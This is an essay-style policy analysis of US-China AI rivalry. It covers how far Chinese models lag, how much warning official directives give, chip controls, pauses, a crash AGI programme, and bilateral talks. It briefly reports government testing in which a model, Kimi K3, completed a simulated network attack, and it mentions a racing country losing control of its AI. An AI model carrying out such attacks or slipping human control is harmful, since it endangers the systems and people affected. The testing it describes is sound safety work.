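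The latest estimates of the lag are longer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from autumn 2026, puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the lag might grow to nine months because of American limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation.

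Some widely quoted gaps are measured in test scores, not time. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a general test of AI models. But small differences in scores near the top of a scale can hide large differences in ability, as the mathematics results for V4 Pro show.

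A lag of four to nine months fits most of this evidence. The lag is shorter on familiar public tests, longer in hacking and unfamiliar engineering, and has probably grown since the summer. All these estimates compare models the testers could use, so they exclude any that a lab keeps for its own staff.

### How much warning official documents would give

Suppose an American laboratory makes an advance that alarms Beijing. The Party centre responds with a directive to pursue AGI, and Chinese laboratories match the advance, though not necessarily in that order. The directive is a useful warning only if it comes before the laboratories catch up, and anyone watching for it then has the time between the two events to prepare.

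Epoch AI estimated in May that L is four months. In that case, the directive appears three months after Chinese laboratories catch up if T is seven months, and one month before they catch up if T is three months. The table also uses an L of eight months, from CAISI's test of DeepSeek, and takes its values of T from Beijing's responses to earlier AI shocks.

| Time from the advance to the directive (T) | Laboratories catch up in 4 months | Laboratories catch up in 8 months |
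|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month's notice | 5 months' notice |
| 5 months | 1 month too late | 3 months' notice |
| 7 months | 3 months too late | 1 month's notice |
| 16 months | 12 months too late | 8 months too late |

The five-month and sixteen-month rows are the better precedents because those responses followed foreign advances rather than DeepSeek's success. None of these responses was an order to build AGI, which might take longer to agree on.

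The calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories start copying the American advance at once, without waiting for the directive, as DeepSeek probably would. If they waited, their L months would begin only when the directive appeared, and Washington would have all of that time to respond. The calculation further assumes that a breakthrough spreads as fast as ordinary model releases have, and that the directive is public, since a secret one would give Washington no notice whatever its date.

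Limits on computing power weaken the example most. Chinese laboratories have kept up with far fewer chips partly because following a proven method takes less computing power than finding it. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. If the American advance consisted of running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at once, Chinese laboratories could know how it worked and still lack the chips to repeat it. L would then be longer. If it were nine months, even a T of seven months would leave two months' notice. In an extreme case, no laboratory could catch up until the state had gathered chips for it. The directive would then have to come first, and the warning would last as long as it took to gather the chips and train a model.

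Official documents therefore give poor warning of abilities that a laboratory can copy with few resources, such as improved hacking, and better warning of abilities that require concentrating chips nationally.

### Six kinds of decision

| US decision | Whose goal could change the answer | What usually matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Chinese models | The firm's, on whether to publish its weights | What the model can do |
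| Protecting American model weights | The Party centre's, on how hard its spies should try | How much damage a stolen model could do |
| Chip controls and blacklists | The Party centre's, on self-reliance and retaliation; a firm's, if Washington wants to single it out | How much a shortage of chips slows the laboratories |
| Pace of US development, including a pause | The laboratories', if the United States slows down alone; the Party centre's, if both countries do | Whether Chinese laboratories can advance without American help |
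| A crash national programme | The Party centre's | Whether American companies already lead |
| Talks with Beijing | The Party centre's | Whether officials know what their laboratories are doing |

### Testing Chinese models

Anyone who downloads a model that can break into a hospital's network can misuse it, whether or not its makers wanted AGI. American officials therefore have reason to test every strong Chinese model, and CAISI has been doing so. As CAISI explained in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, its duties include assessing adversaries' AI systems and looking for security flaws and foreign influence in them. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that month, and found it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models.

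A firm's release plans affect how urgent a test is. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI issued their test results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack software, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. If K3 had matched the best American models, four days would have given companies very little time to repair their systems.

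The state's goals matter more when testers decide what to look for, such as answers slanted towards official positions. They would also matter if Beijing ended open releases, because American testers would then have to use the company's own servers, where the company could change the model or refuse access.

### Protecting American model weights

If China stole a leading American model's weights, it could get in a day what took the laboratory months to train, and the measured lag between Chinese and American models would no longer describe what China had. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on whether the government should build superintelligence, claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but laboratories that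 hire internationally and want to move fast are plausible targets.

China's intelligence services already have a reason to steal a model that finds security flaws, whether or not the Party centre wants AGI. If it does, it would presumably tell them to try harder. Good security takes years to build, and a stolen model can't be recovered. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for evidence of Beijing's intentions before securing models, even if that evidence eventually came.

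*The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it will have a clear path to competing, unless American laboratories become much more secure. This is the strongest reason to care what the Party centre wants, but the essay recommends tightening security before anyone knows what the centre wants.

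Stopping distillation takes different defences, because the copier needs only the model's answers, not its weights. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, The Korea Times reported. The accusation is about companies, and the goal that matters here is their commercial wish for a better product, since a laboratory that only wanted to sell cheap coding agents would gain as much from distillation as one that wanted AGI.

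### Chip controls and blacklists

The argument for export controls depends on what chips enable Chinese laboratories to do, whatever goals the laboratories state. Alibaba can buy processors to serve its cloud customers and later use the same processors to train a model. Officials in Beijing can also redirect chips after they arrive. A buyer's stated goal is therefore weak evidence of how the chips will be used.

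Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the value of export controls depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is near, delaying China by a few months could matter enormously. If it is far off, controls mainly deprive American suppliers of the world's largest chip market and may not work anyway. The reasoning is sound, but the essay also says that AI progress had plateaued, which CAISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5-level models contradicts. Either way, the value of the controls depends on the state of the technology rather than on whether Beijing believes in superintelligence.

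For US decisions on chip sales, the Party centre's wish for self-reliance matters more than any view it has of AGI. On 20 November 2026 Donald Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Beijing's import limits suggest that it wants domestic chips whether or not Washington sells, which weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. Controls may still be useful, because Chinese factories can't yet meet demand.

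Beijing's readiness to retaliate also affects how much controls hurt the United States, and only the Party centre can decide how far a dispute over them goes. After Washington's new curbs in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China had suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that industry needs, but the suspension was also due to expire that month.

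Blacklisting is the one chip decision in which a single firm's goals might matter. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its list of companies that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence, saying it had helped modernise China's military. Officials could also argue for blacklisting a laboratory that wants AI to build its own successor, because it would use 10,000 chips differently from a firm serving customers. But a blacklisted firm can still use chips through rented data centres or a larger partner, and Z.ai has produced some of China's best models since it was blacklisted. A firm's ties and conduct are also easier to prove than its founder's ambitions.

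### The pace of American development

Safety rules, a pause by the United States alone and a joint pause with China would delay American laboratories by very different amounts, and a different Chinese actor's goals matter for each. People who want to preserve the American lead usually oppose anything that might slow those laboratories. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted.

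Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change the American lead so little that "even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, the decision to adopt them should not depend on any Chinese actor's goals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes that a lead can last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months.

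Abiri's figures are differences in scores, so they poorly measure how fast a lead disappears, and CAISI's tests suggest that a substantial lead survived. His argument also supports his opponents in one respect, because if leads vanish quickly, a pause would quickly erase one. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead helps safety, since a country that is well ahead has time to slow down at the dangerous moment.

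The effect of a pause by the United States alone depends on what Chinese laboratories would do next. If American laboratories paused for six months with a lead of six and a half months, Chinese laboratories working at their usual speed would almost catch up. But that speed depends partly on American chips and on training with the outputs of American models, which would help Chinese laboratories much more in reaching the existing frontier than in passing it. 80,000 Hours therefore argues that people who think the United States cannot slow down because of China should reconsider.

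The argument for a unilateral US pause assumes that Washington would enforce its chip controls throughout, and that Chinese laboratories are bad at finding new methods. The second assumption is doubtful. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek would probably continue whatever the Americans did, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degrees in China, although Yao Shunyu of Tencent has said that Chinese teams tend to wait for methods that others have proven. A decision to pause alone should therefore depend on the ambitions and skill of a few Chinese laboratories, and official documents contain very little about these.

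For both countries to pause, the Party centre would have to agree and then enforce the pause on companies whose founders might dislike it. The companies' goals would still affect how much cheating to expect.

### A crash national programme

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Its 2025 report recommended a national goal for a different technology, "Quantum First" by 2030. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could pursue that influence by selling cheap models and robots abroad, so the assessment is serious evidence of rivalry but does not show that Beijing is racing to AGI.

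The Party centre's goals matter more to a crash programme than to any other decision except talks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. AGI is technically possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else.
3. A country's safety depends on who gets that power.
4. Somebody else is racing or soon will be.

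Only the last assumption concerns a rival's goals. The two philosophers model the racers' view as a game in which each country either races or holds back. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. On these numbers, the United States should race even if it learns that China is not racing, so the assumption about China makes no difference.

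Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ranking because they think racing endangers the winner too. A racing country might lose control of its own AI, or provoke a rival into attacking before it finishes. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 points and racing together 1, with the other values unchanged. If p is the probability that China races, racing is worth 2 − p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3p. Racing is then the better choice only if p is above one half, so the decision depends on the Party centre's intentions. The points are invented, so the exact threshold means little.

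For the US decision on whether to launch a crash AGI programme, the relevant rival is the Party centre rather than DeepSeek or Moonshot, because no Chinese laboratory could match a national programme alone. The public signs of mobilisation are mostly missing, so the probability that China is now running such a programme looks well below one half. The warning-time example is still a reason not to relax completely. A Chinese programme that needed a great many chips would give some warning, which is a reason to prepare the slowest parts of an American response, such as secure data centres, without launching a crash effort.

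A programme would also need much better security before it could help. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about Chinese access to the laboratories, an American sprint would speed up China's progress as well.

### Talks with Beijing

Liang could promise an American official that DeepSeek would report every dangerous failure, but he could not make that promise for Alibaba, and Beijing could overrule him. Talks between governments therefore depend on the Party centre. In those talks, the centre's views on AGI matter less than whether it fears accidents, wants stable relations and can make its companies comply.

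American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

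The name of the dialogue is weak evidence of Beijing's view of superintelligence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

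On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency reported Xi's remarks in more general terms, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

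The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", although he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. When an NBC interviewer asked what the minimum safeguards would involve, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian news site Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The agreement is evidence that both leaders want to be seen managing the risk, but it does not yet limit any laboratory.

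The incident channel is the easiest part to make work, but it still needs new domestic rules. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report to each other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a likely case, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without reporting rules, the Party centre could join the channel in good faith and still have nothing to send, because the laboratory would know about an accident before any official did.

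The capability gap also affects the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits that keep it behind, and the leading country has less reason to reveal how it tests its models.

### Whether assuming a race causes one

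An American government that believed China was racing to AGI would avoid rules that slowed American laboratories and try to slow China's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect Chinese leaders to notice the heavy American spending and the chip restrictions. Those leaders might then conclude that they had to race too, which would make the American belief true even if it had been false at first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about the balance of power. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, is two months behind by the company's tests and eight by CAISI's. States that fear a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI will lead to such a war soon,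 since most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

One objection to American restraint is that Beijing will come to take AGI seriously anyway. Aschenbrenner's essay treats this as a matter of time, and on that view restraint would only waste the months before it happens. Better models might be enough to persuade Chinese leaders without any American talk of a race. Officials in Beijing pressed companies to match Anthropic's Mythos because of what the model could do, and Anthropic would probably have built it even if no American politician had mentioned a race.

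So far the evidence does not fully support either side. The commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and two years later Beijing had not started one. This is some evidence that words alone do not provoke a race, but it is a weak test because the US government never acted on the recommendation. Chip controls have had a clearer effect, strengthening Beijing's drive for domestic chips, but that drive is not a race to AGI.

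The risk of provoking Beijing therefore depends on the US decision. Testing a published Chinese model or protecting the weights of American models gives Beijing little new reason to race. A US crash programme openly aimed at AGI would give it a strong reason, and would also give Chinese laboratories their best argument yet for state money and chips.
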